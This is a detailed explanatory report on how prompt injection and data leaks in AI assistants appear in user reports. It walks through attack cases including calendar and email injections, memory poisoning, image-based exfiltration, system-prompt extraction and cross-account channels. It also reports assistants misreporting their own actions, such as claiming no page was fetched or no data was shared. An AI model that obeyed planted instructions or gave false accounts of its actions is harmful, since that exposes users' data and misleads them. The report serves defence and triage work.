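# Detecting prompt injection and data leaks from user reports of AI assistants

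## How assistants are manipulated or leak data, and what a user report is

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks using a large language model, which is software that generates text. Many assistants can also open web pages, search a mailbox and send messages, which gives attackers a reason to interfere with them. An attacker can plant text that changes what an assistant does. A fault in the provider's systems can also show one customer's data to another, without any attacker. In both cases, the first person able to notice may be an ordinary user who sees an odd reply.

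A *user report* is any complaint about an assistant's output that reaches its provider (the company that runs the model) or its operator (the business that built a product on it). This includes thumbs-down ratings and public posts that someone at either company reads. Users can describe a symptom but usually not its cause, because most of the text the model used to produce the reply never appeared on their screen.

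### How an assistant's context comes together

That text is the model's *context*, which is everything it receives when it writes a reply. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists the usual parts. The software usually starts with the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions, which users normally don't see. It then adds the conversation so far, or a summary if the conversation has grown too long. It may also add memory (notes the assistant saved in earlier sessions) and documents found by a search. Then the model runs. If it outputs a request to use a tool, such as a web browser, the software carries out the request, appends the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, so one short question can add dozens of pages to the context.

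Providers label each part of the model's input. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, gives every message a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool) and ranks the roles by authority, with system messages above developer messages and developer messages above the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority. The model may use them as information but should ignore any instructions in them, unless someone with authority has told it otherwise. Users typically see their own messages, the replies and perhaps some of the tool traffic. They may not know that a system message exists, or that the software has cut the start of a long conversation.

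Models are trained to follow the ranking, but nothing in their design enforces it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. Attackers used to slip commands into web forms, and databases ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database could never run a customer's surname as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, including any labels. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares language models to old telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a whistle could command the switch. The fix was to give the signals a separate channel, which language models don't have.

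*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much role labels affect a model. The researchers wrapped passages of ordinary web text in every role label and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then tested it on a short conversation about gardening. When the model's own reasoning was correctly labelled, the classifier gave it an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning. That probability was 83% with all labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as the user's words, while the probability for "user" in the relabelled version was 2%, so the style of the writing far outweighed the label. This was a case study on one small open model, but the team found the same pattern in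 others. The confusion also made attacks more likely to succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier showed the least confusion to 70% where it showed the most.

Defences against prompt injection had become good by mid-2026. The software developer Simon Willison follows them month by month in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. One public challenge invited people to extract a secret from an assistant by sending it email, and about 6,000 attempts failed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts against its coding assistant, Claude Code, also failed. Weeks later the researcher Johann Rehberger got past the same defence with a trick that he said worked 80% of the time, though it relied more on a malicious file than on planted instructions. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's view that the problem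 is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". An attacker who plants text on a busy page gets a new attempt with every visitor, so even a low success rate leaves victims.

### Attacks, leaks and inventions

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. In *direct* injection, the person typing supplies the hostile text. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes users who talked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a vehicle for $1, though the dealership declined to honour the deal. In *indirect* injection, the hostile text is in something the assistant reads, such as a page, email or file. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

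A person who injects text directly is the attacker and has no reason to complain. With indirect injection, the user is often the one harmed, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out. Complaints from victims will therefore be mostly about indirect injection.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to break its own content rules, without attacking a third party. An example is coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to make an illegal drug. Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. NIST also groups jailbreaks and direct injection together as "direct prompting attacks". A report that uses either term may therefore describe the other kind of attack.

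*Exfiltration* means sending data from the user's conversation or accounts to an outsider. It is often the purpose of an injection. Willison describes a case from January 2026 involving the email product Superhuman. When a user asked its assistant to summarise recent mail, one hostile message could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial or medical, to an attacker's online form.

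A *cross-user leak* occurs when one customer's data appears in another customer's session. For example, a man asks a shop's assistant where his parcel is and gets a stranger's name and street. This can happen without an attack if the shop's software fetches the wrong record. A *hallucination* is fluent output that the model made up and that matches no real source, such as a plausible address in a town that has no such street, which looks the same on the screen as a stranger's real address.

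In 2024 Kaspersky's researchers looked for prompt injections by searching the open web and their own collections of scam pages and emails for stock phrases. They found just under a thousand pages containing such phrases. The injections among them came from job seekers, advertisers, protesters and jokers, and none of the spam or scam pages used the technique for a malicious purpose. In November 2025 OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) still reported no significant adoption by attackers. That has begun to change. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. None of these sources gives a rate at which people encounter hostile injections. A provider would like to know the *base rate*, the share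 of all reports that describe a real security problem, and there is every reason to expect it to be small.

### What monitors watch and what users know

Providers don't wait for complaints. They run automated monitors, many of them language models themselves, at three points.

The first place to detect an attack is the input, where a monitor scans incoming pages and emails for text that looks like an injection. This catches crude attempts, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that such filters usually miss the more developed attacks, which read like routine office mail. Spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, and the filter often lacks the "necessary context". NIST adds that a monitor built on a language model may share the weaknesses of the model it guards.

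Tool calls are the second point. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a separate model reviews the conversation before each action and decides whether the action matches what the user asked for. In an Anthropic study that Willison quotes, experimenters replaced one permission request in a session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. This is a reason to doubt that users will catch attacks, although clicking "approve" in the middle of a task is different from reading a finished answer.

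OpenAI checks the model's output for links or requests that would send information from the conversation to a third party, and the software blocks them or asks the user to confirm. Providers can also compare a reply with the system prompt to see whether the reply reveals it.

A user's report can add mainly knowledge that was never in the context, such as what the request was for. A monitor can have the words of the request, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it may err when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it lacks background. OpenAI gives the example of an apartment listing with planted text that pushes the assistant to recommend that apartment regardless of the user's criteria. No data leaks, no forbidden tool runs, and the reply reads like an ordinary recommendation, but the user may see at once that the apartment is a poor choice.

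Users also have a sense of what is unusual for their assistant. Someone who has had the same assistant summarise reports every morning for a year will probably notice when a summary ends in a sales pitch. Users also know which facts are their own. A monitor can detect a phone number in a reply, but the user knows whether it belongs to her sister or to a stranger.

Technical defences make this kind of knowledge more valuable over time. In 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits the outgoing requests an attacker could use to carry data away. OpenAI says the setting doesn't stop injected text from reaching the model and making the answer wrong, so when it blocks a theft, a wrong answer is the symptom that remains.

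### One report from start to finish

Suppose Ines asks her assistant to summarise a web page that compares travel insurance policies. The summary is fine, except that it ends by inviting her to check her eligibility at a web address she doesn't recognise. She didn't ask for a link and can't find this one on the original page, so she presses the report button, chooses "other" from the menu and types "where did this link come from?"

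She couldn't see a reader's comment at the foot of the page, written in white letters on a white background. The browsing tool had fetched it along with the article, and the model had treated it as part of its task. The input monitor had let the comment through because it read like a notice from the site's owner. The only tool call opened the page she had named, and the output check found none of her data in the link.

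Two days later the complaint reaches an analyst. She opens the *trace*, the provider's stored record of the interaction, and finds the comment in the fetched page. To make sure, she runs the same request 20 times against the saved page, and the link appears 7 times. She then searches other traces for the same address and finds it in 41 more conversations. Three of those users opened it. The company blocks the address and warns them.

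The case went well because six questions all had convenient answers, and in practice any of them can go the other way:

1. Was it noticed? Ines might have skimmed the last line, or taken the link for a helpful extra.
2. Was it reported? She might have shrugged and closed the window.
3. Did the evidence survive? If the provider had deleted the trace, or the button had sent only her comment, the analyst would have had one sentence to go on.
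4. Is it a security matter? "Where did this link come from?" sits in a queue with complaints about tone, wrong dates and broken formatting. *Triage* is the work of deciding which of them to investigate, in what order and by whom.
5. Is it real? The model could have invented the address, or copied an ordinary advertisement. A single rerun would not have settled it. One injection that outside researchers reported to OpenAI worked in only half of the tests, so one clean result says little.
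6. Who else was hit? Ines can't know. Only the provider or operator, with everyone's traces, can look.

The first three multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that one victim in five notices, one in ten of those reports it, and half of the reports include usable evidence. Then one victim in a hundred produces a usable report. If 300 people meet the same planted comment and act independently, the chance of at least one usable report is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, but it is only 1% if the attacker writes to a single accountant.

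## What prompt injection looks like to the user

Ines could complain because the injection showed her a link she hadn't asked for. Some injections have much more obvious effects, such as a stream of abuse, and others produce nothing visible. Reports often contain only the symptom, so it makes sense to sort attacks by symptom first and by technique later. As far as the published accounts show, none of the cases below began with a victim's complaint. Researchers staged most of them, and security companies found the others by examining email.

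### Output that is obviously wrong

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants with calendar invitations. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, and sent an invitation whose title contained instructions for the assistant. On permissive settings, Google Calendar added the event without waiting for the victim to accept. The attack took effect only when the victim asked about upcoming events and the assistant fetched the event titles into its context, including the hostile one. Part of that title imitated the end of the calendar data, so the words that followed looked like new instructions.

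In one demonstration, the user asked Google Assistant for his meetings, and it told him that he had a disease, that his family hated him and that it wished him dead. In another, the user thanked Gemini for listing his events, and Gemini recommended investing in a Kickstarter project, with a link. The researchers used only their own accounts. A real victim of the first attack would certainly notice it, but he would probably report that the assistant had been abusive, which sounds like a fault in the model rather than an attack through his calendar.

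Sudden promotion also appeared in *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, a June 2026 test by the search-marketing site Search Engine World. The test began with something close to a user report. A client had found a page about its product that it didn't control, and asked whether the page's author could influence what assistants told customers. The testers invented a brand of earbuds and gave each of 12 assistants its own copy of a fake review page. In text placed off the screen, they instructed any AI reader to call the earbuds the best available and to end its reply with a code unique to that copy. Server logs recorded which assistants opened the page.

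Nine did, and one of them, Mistral, followed the instruction. It summarised the review, including complaints about the battery, then added that these were the best earbuds on the market, followed by the code. The code existed only in the hidden text, which is good evidence that the text caused the promotion. The test provides much weaker evidence about the other eight, because seven of them got only one run and the instruction was deliberately crude.

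Microsoft's Copilot never opened the page, but it still recommended a real product with a similar name and listed price ranges and user ratings. A customer who saw this could easily suspect hidden advertising, although no hostile text had reached the model.

### A false alert after a normal answer

Some injections let the assistant do its job, then make it add something false in the same tone. 0din, a programme run by the software organisation Mozilla, rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems and has described how this works with email. The attacker writes an ordinary message and adds an instruction in white or zero-size letters. Spam filters detect only harmless text. When the recipient asks Gemini for a summary, Gemini processes the email's underlying code, including the hidden instruction, and ends the summary with a false security warning that urges the recipient to call a number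 or visit a site. The programme's manager discovered the flaw in 2025, according to Tom's Guide, and Google said at the time that it had no evidence of real attacks.

One of the real emails that Barracuda described in October 2026 was an invoice with hidden instructions for the summarising assistant to add a fake priority action changing a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then have paid the attacker. In the campaign that Barracuda analysed most closely, the injection could make the assistant's summary present an ordinary phishing email as urgent, even if the recipient had overlooked the email itself. Mascellino notes that Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

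*ChatGPhish* (2026), by the security company Permiso, describes an attack that uses web pages instead. The attacker adds text to a page that otherwise looks normal, such as the description of a software project. A visitor opens the page in Firefox and uses the browser's menu to ask ChatGPT for a summary. In Permiso's tests, the reply gave an accurate summary, then a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, and then a link. Nothing on the screen showed that the notice came from the page. In a variant, the reply displayed a QR code. Scanning it opens the address on the user's phone, so the computer's browser can't preview or block it.

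Permiso had trouble getting OpenAI to accept this as a security problem. It reported the flaw on April 29, 2026, and OpenAI marked the report "Not Reproducible" because it lacked detail. Permiso resubmitted it with screenshots and fuller steps. OpenAI classified the new version first as not applicable and then as a duplicate, so someone else had evidently reported the issue earlier. A user who writes "strange security message after my summary" can't expect a better response than professionals with screenshots got.

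### An action nobody requested

The calendar attacks could also make Gemini take actions. After a user asked it to read his events for the week, Gemini deleted one at random. In other demonstrations, it turned on the boiler, opened the windows or switched on the lights in the user's apartment. On Android phones, it opened the video-call app Zoom and streamed the user to the attacker's meeting.

Google had built Gemini to make this difficult. A central model receives the user's request and hands tasks to helpers, such as one for the calendar and another for home devices. Only the central model can start a helper, so text in the calendar could not control the windows directly. But the calendar helper passed the event titles back to the central model, and the hostile title contained an instruction to wait until the user wrote "thanks" or something similar. When he did, the central model started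 the home helper.

The user thanks his assistant, and the windows open. He has no reason to mention a stranger's invitation in his report, and an analyst who examines only his last message will find nothing hostile, because the instruction entered the conversation at least one message earlier.

Nassi and colleagues reported the techniques to Google in February 2025. In a statement that June, Google described them as "theoretical", though the researchers had filmed them working on the live product. By then Google had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected text. When a confirmation works as intended, the user sees a question about opening a window she never mentioned, instead of the window opening. The question is still worth reporting. Google didn't treat the matter as closed, and Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous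 approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

### A change that outlasts the conversation

An attacker who gets a false sentence into an assistant's memory doesn't need to reach the user again. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) explains that the sentence affects every later request that recalls it.

Microsoft (2026) found ordinary companies attempting prompt injection through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The visitor gets the summary. If the assistant complies with the instruction, it also saves the company to its memory, and it ranks the company first when the visitor asks for a recommendation weeks later.

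This case falls between direct and indirect injection because the company wrote the text, but it arrives in the user's message. A model that gives user messages more authority than web pages will give the company's text that same authority. The user has a chance to catch it, because the whole request appears in the link's address and then in the input box.

Microsoft's security researchers discovered the practice by reviewing AI-related links in email traffic. Over 60 days they found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. One of the companies sold security products. Free tools generate such buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to build a "presence in AI memory". The 50 prompts were attempts, and Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked or how many memories changed. Success varied between assistants and over time. In several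 cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier in Copilot.

Documents can contain the same kind of request. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes a common pattern in which text at the end of an uploaded file is written as if the user were changing the subject. The text includes instructions for the assistant to save something to the user's profile, confirm that it has done so and continue with the document. The only visible sign may be the confirmation, which appears in the middle of an answer about something else.

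An entry can stay in memory for a long time. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for poisoned memory, an instruction from an email entered an agent's memory in the first session. Just before session 20, the memory software was still supplying it at the top of the list. In another test, a search of the agent's memory returned a harmless fact linked to the poisoned entry, but not the poisoned entry itself. The software then followed the link and added both to the context.

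Users can sometimes find the cause themselves, since most assistants let people view and delete what the assistant has saved. "It has a note about me that I never wrote" is a much more useful complaint than "it keeps recommending the same company", because it points to the planted text. Microsoft expects few users to know where to look.

### Advice that looks normal

Memory poisoning often leads to biased advice, but the bias can also come from a page the assistant has just read, as in OpenAI's example of the planted apartment listing. The user gets a fluent answer to her question and can detect the bias only if she knows the subject or compares the answer with one from another source.

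Sometimes prompt injection harms someone other than the user. If a hidden line in a CV makes a recruiter's software rate the applicant highly, the recruiter sees a strong applicant and has no reason to complain. The other applicants are worse off, but they never see the software's output.

An assistant can also give bad advice without prompt injection. Search Engine World's fake review included a visible, unsupported claim that the battery failed after three months. Of the eight assistants that answered from the page, four repeated this as fact and four marked it as doubtful. The claim contained no instruction, so it wasn't prompt injection, but a customer who received the bad advice couldn't tell it from advice caused by an injection.

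Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give its references. That may expose a planted source, but an assistant's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. In the earbuds test, Perplexity said twice that it couldn't retrieve the page, but the server log showed that it had fetched the page both times. Perplexity's suggested follow-up questions also repeated the battery claim.

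### Nothing on the screen

An attack can succeed without changing the reply noticeably. Permiso showed this with images. If an injection makes ChatGPT include a picture stored on the attacker's server, displaying the reply sends a request to that server. The attacker learns the user's IP address, what browser she uses and exactly when she read the answer. If the picture is tiny or dull, she sees nothing to report. Theft of the conversation can also go unnoticed.

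Software developers face a variant of this. Barracuda gives the example of poisoned online documentation that leads a coding assistant to insert a line into a program's login code. The line sends passwords or keys to the attacker. Anyone who reads the code can see the line, but it looks like part of the work the developer requested.

### Injection text on public web pages

An analyst who follows up a complaint may find an injection in the page that the assistant read. This is weaker evidence of an attack than it seems, because most injections on the web aren't aimed at ordinary users.

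In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the largest published count of injections. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one page in 124,000. More than half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials that quote injections. Targeted searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

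The table gives the aims that the researchers inferred, from the most common to the rarest. An injection can have more than one aim.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Likely effect on the screen if a model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the output | 8,894 | 1,864 | Random numbers, nonsense or an overlong reply |
| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 | A refusal or a gap in the answer |
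| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | An odd word or phrase in text the assistant wrote |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Off-topic text |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 | A recommendation that looks normal |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Hidden instructions or secrets in the reply |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but its main targets are programs that copy websites, often to collect data for AI companies. Most of the injected text came from the sites' own operators. Comments and other contributions from visitors, the route that Ines's attacker used, accounted for only 220 of the 12,075 injections in Common Crawl. About 87% of all the injections were invisible to human readers. Many were in headers, the technical lines that a server sends before the page.

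Injected text also often stays on a page for a year or more. Among pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy. An analyst who finds an injection today may be looking at an old anti-scraping notice unrelated to the complaint, so she still has to check that the instructions in the text match what the user saw.

In a study published in April 2026, Google searched several editions of Common Crawl for phrases typical of prompt injection. It used Gemini to assess whether each match looked out of place, and people then reviewed the results. They found search-engine marketing, attempts to keep AI agents away, and pranks such as an invisible request to change the assistant's tone. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Some text was meant to help readers by asking assistants to add useful context to their summaries.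 A small number of injections aimed to steal data or delete the user's files, and most of these looked like experiments or pranks.

Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or several thousand. By August, criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect injection, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

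Both surveys probably miss the attacks that matter most. They searched for known phrases, which a careful attacker avoids, and Common Crawl contains no private email and little social media. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of their injections tried to replace the model's task. That figure partly reflects how they searched, because many of their search phrases were commands to ignore earlier instructions.

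### When the assistant warns its user

Some users will report an injection because the assistant told them about it. In the earbuds test, Claude, Grok and Kimi all refused the hidden instruction and pointed it out. Kimi added that a page trying to manipulate AI summaries isn't trustworthy. A customer who read this might well report the attack to the shop, the page's owner or the assistant's provider, even though it had failed.

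Reports of injections that the assistant pointed out could easily outnumber reports of successful attacks. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing 100 different injections, in four formats, and asked for summaries. In 5,200 runs, the models followed the injected instruction 81 times and pointed out the injection 838 times, about ten times as often. The closed commercial models followed it 5 times and pointed it out 201 times. In about seven runs out of ten, the model did neither and produced no error, so a user would have seen an ordinary summary. Most of the injections were crude, and well-disguised ones should trigger fewer warnings.

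Models followed 3.9% of injections when they received the page as plain text and 1.1% when they received its underlying code, which can show that a passage is hidden. Part of that gap exists only because the code was longer and caused more outright failures.

Providers can choose how much the user learns. According to Google's help page, Gemini in Gmail and its other office products warns users that content has security risks. It may also leave the suspicious content out of its answer, or not answer at all. Someone who asks for a summary of her inbox and gets none may report a broken feature, even though a defence has worked. *Hidden in Memory* includes a set of protective instructions that tells the assistant to ignore any request in a document to save a memory, and not to mention the request to the user. This spares people an alarming message, but it also means that no user will report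 the document.

A warning doesn't prove that the attack failed. In six of the 5,200 runs, the model identified the injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German as the hidden text required.

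## What leaked information looks like and where it comes from

Prompt injection puts an outsider's text into a conversation, while a leak exposes text to someone who shouldn't see it. The provider needs to know where leaked text came from because the source determines which system to repair and whom to warn.

The person who sees a leak is often not the person it harms. When a man asked the shop's assistant about a parcel, it replied with a stranger's name and street. This harmed only the stranger, who lost some privacy and has no way of finding out. The table sorts leaks by the source of the exposed text.

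| Source of the text | How it gets out | Who sees it | Whom it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's system prompt | The model repeats it | The person chatting, who often asked for it | The operator, and anyone whose data is in the prompt |
| Another customer's data | Software fetches or delivers the wrong record | A customer with no part in it | The customer whose record it is |
| The user's own data | A feature or fault carries it to another part of the account | The user, and sometimes an outsider | Often nobody |
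| Memorised training data | The model recites it | Whoever gets the reply | Someone who may never have used the assistant |
| The user's conversation or accounts | An attacker makes the assistant send it | The attacker | The user |
| Stored, forwarded or resold prompts | An intruder, supplier or reseller copies them | Whoever has the copy | The user, and often her employer |

### The operator's system prompt

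The system prompt is part of the model's context, so the model can repeat it to the user. Public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub contain system prompts that outsiders extracted from more than 30 AI products. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested how many models would reveal a secret from their system prompt under pressure.

The test covered the 363 models listed in October 2026 by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Each model received a system prompt with a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, even in a poem or a riddle. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to talk the model into giving up the code. Software checked each reply for an exact match, so the result didn't depend on anyone's judgement. It also blanked out the code before the agent saw the reply,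 so the agent couldn't carry the code from one conversation into the next. Once a model had revealed its code, the agent dropped that model and worked on the rest.

The agent got the code from 296 models, about 86% of those it could test. It failed with another 50, and 17 were untestable, for example because they produced only audio or were no longer available. In one stretch, the agent ran unsupervised for about five and a half hours and added 59 models to the total. It also succeeded with four models released after the freeze. Of the 300 successes, 170 involved a language other than English, most often French.

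One success in any number of attempts counted, so these figures describe persistent attackers and don't show how often a model would reveal its prompt to someone who asks once. The catalogue also includes many cheap or specialised models, such as ones built for role-play, although three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models revealed the code too. The code had no stated meaning, and the study didn't test whether models would be less likely to reveal a credit card number.

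Whether such a leak matters depends on what the operator put in the prompt. Most of a typical prompt describes the assistant's role, manner and tools, and a leaked instruction to sound cheerful would at worst be embarrassing. Serpa and colleagues report that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, tells operators not to treat the prompt as secret or rely on it for security.

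Operators don't always follow that advice. OWASP warns that prompts sometimes contain database passwords or API keys, which are codes that let a program use a paid service. Serpa and colleagues show the difference with their own 16-character string. The string is worthless on its own, but if the prompt describes it as an API key, anyone who reads it can run up charges on the owner's account. If it opens the customer database, the leak can lead to the theft of every customer's record. An analyst who receives the complaint "it showed me its instructions" therefore has to read the instructions before deciding how urgent the complaint is.

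A prompt can also be worth stealing without containing a secret. Suppose a shop's only limit on discounts is an instruction in the prompt never to go above 20%. A customer who reads it learns exactly what to argue against and has little reason to report the leak.

### Another customer's data

A cross-user leak can happen without any mistake by the model. If the surrounding software puts another customer's record into the context, an accurate answer exposes that customer's data.

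This can happen when a filter on retrieved documents is missing. A business may keep all its customers' documents in a single search index and rely on a filter to limit each search to the customer who is asking. If a programmer forgets the filter, or an update removes it, the search returns the passages that best match the question, whoever owns them. "What was on my March invoice?" matches every customer's March invoice, and the model receives one of them and summarises it correctly. The fault lasts until someone fixes it, so an analyst who asks a similar question before then has a good chance of reproducing the leak.

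Shared caches cause leaks that are harder to catch. A cache keeps a copy of a result so that the software doesn't have to produce it twice, which is fine for a shop's opening hours. But if the software files each answer by question and not by customer, the next person to ask "where is my parcel?" gets the previous person's answer. The leak stops once the stored copy expires, so an analyst who tries the question an hour later may see nothing wrong.

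Software can also fetch the right record for the right customer and then deliver it to someone else. The best-documented case is a ChatGPT bug from March 2023, which involved both this kind of misrouting and a cache. According to OpenAI's detailed explanation, ChatGPT's servers kept users' information in a cache called Redis to avoid querying the main database for every request. The servers communicated with the cache through a pool of shared connections. A server would take a connection from the pool, send a request, collect the reply and return the connection.

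The bug appeared when something cancelled a request after it had gone out but before the server had collected the reply. The connection went back into the pool with the reply still waiting in it, and the next request on that connection received the leftover reply. Usually this was the wrong type of data and the user got an error message, but occasionally it was the right type, and the software accepted it as valid even though it belonged to another user.

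At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, March 20, a change OpenAI made to its servers caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some users then found the titles of strangers' chats in their own chat history, and they may also have been able to see the first message of someone else's new conversation. Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data* reports that users posted screenshots of the titles on Reddit and that OpenAI responded by taking ChatGPT offline for nearly 10 hours. Engadget dates the shutdown to Tuesday, but OpenAI dates it to Monday. Engadget also describes a user exploiting the bug, but by OpenAI's account, the leak didn't require users to do anything unusual.

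The users' screenshots of chat titles showed the less serious part of the leak. While investigating their complaints, OpenAI found that the same bug might have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. Subscribers who opened the page for managing their subscription could have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. Some confirmation emails containing card details also went to the wrong people. Full card numbers were never visible, and OpenAI believed that very few people's data had actually reached anyone else.

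The people whose titles appeared on Reddit would have seen nothing wrong in their own accounts. OpenAI had to combine several sources of data to identify the users whose payment details were at risk, and then contacted them. It also added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it, and improved its logging to show if the fault returned. Nobody could dismiss the card details as a hallucination, because the billing page displays stored records, not text from a language model. Reports of strangers' data in a chatbot's replies are harder to judge and often disputed.

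In September 2026, Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point, published a way to deliberately move data between ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT can write and run small programs in a container, a closed-off workspace that should be separate for each account. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that containers belonging to different accounts could reach the same internal service, which supplied software packages. One container could leave information in the package descriptions for another to read.

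eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) describes the steps. The attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session. The victim might paste in a hostile prompt, open a shared conversation that already contained one, or use a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions) with the instruction hidden in its settings. After that, a single ordinary message was enough. ChatGPT answered the victim's question normally. It also collected the attacker's command from the shared service, carried it out with whatever access the victim had granted, and left the result there for the attacker's account. In the demonstration, the result was email data from the victim's Gmail.

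The attacker didn't need a password or a server to receive the data, so a monitor that checks for data going to outside websites might have detected nothing. The channel had stopped working by the time Check Point finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the service involved.

In both cases, one customer's data reached another customer. The recipients in 2023 were bystanders, and some of them complained within hours, but in the Check Point attack only the attacker receives the data, and the victim sees a normal answer.

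### The user's own data in an unexpected place

Sometimes the surprising text is information the user gave the assistant earlier. For example, a user might mention a job interview in June, then ask for a recipe in September and have the assistant wish her luck in the new job. If she has forgotten that the assistant has a memory, this looks like spying. She may report a leak even though nobody else has seen her information and the assistant has worked as intended.

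Real faults can produce the same symptom. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a post on a security research blog, describes a fault that OpenAI fixed in May 2024. Each user had her own container for files and programs, but all the custom GPTs she used shared it, so a GPT built by a stranger could read or overwrite files she had given only to another GPT or to ChatGPT itself.

The user might have noticed if a GPT mentioned a document she had never shown it, but not if it read the document without mentioning it. The harm also depended on whether the GPT could send the file's contents to its builder, which she couldn't have seen either. A complaint that a GPT mentioned an unshared document is worth checking even when the screenshot shows only the user's own data.

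### Memorised training data

Models memorise some of their training text, and the right prompt can make them reproduce it. 404 Media reported that researchers at Google DeepMind had made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. The researchers told OpenAI on August 30, 2023 and published after OpenAI had blocked the method. When 404 Media's reporters tried the method, ChatGPT refused.

Blocking a request doesn't remove the memorised text from the model, so a different request might still extract it. *Five things privacy experts know about AI*, a privacy specialist's post, makes the stronger claims that such ad hoc protections don't work and that larger models leak more.

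The person harmed may never have used an AI product. Scientific American describes an artist who found a private diagnostic image of herself in LAION, a database of pictures that developers use to train image generators. It also contained medical-record photographs of thousands of other people, and nobody can say exactly how they got there. The artist found her picture in the database rather than in a model's output, so this is a case of private material going into training. If a model did reproduce such material, whoever saw it would probably be a stranger who didn't recognise it as private.

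A user who receives a real phone number in a reply can't tell whether the model memorised it, took it from a web page while answering, or got it from another customer's record. The provider can narrow this down by checking the trace, which would show the web page or customer's record if the number came from one.

### Data sent to an outsider

With exfiltration, the leaked text goes to the attacker and usually doesn't appear on the victim's screen. The theft from the email assistant Superhuman worked this way, and Willison traces it to the product's rule about which images to load. Superhuman blocked images from most websites but allowed them from Google's documents site. Google Forms is on the same site, accepts data from anyone, and saves information contained in a web address when a program requests that address. The injection made the assistant display an "image" whose address contained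 the text of the user's emails, so loading the image sent the emails to the attacker's form.

Data could also leak from the workspace where ChatGPT runs programs. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026), published in March, describes a hidden connection from that supposedly isolated workspace to the public internet. One hostile prompt could make an ordinary conversation leak the user's messages and uploaded files, and a custom GPT could exploit the same weakness. OpenAI fixed it on February 20, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

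Security MEA's *ChatGPT Data‑Leak Flaw Forces Rethink of AI Vendor Security* reports that the user sees nothing unusual during this attack. In the demonstration, the assistant said it had shared no data when asked, while an outsider was receiving a patient's details. A suspicious user who asked the assistant would have felt reassured and might have dropped the matter.

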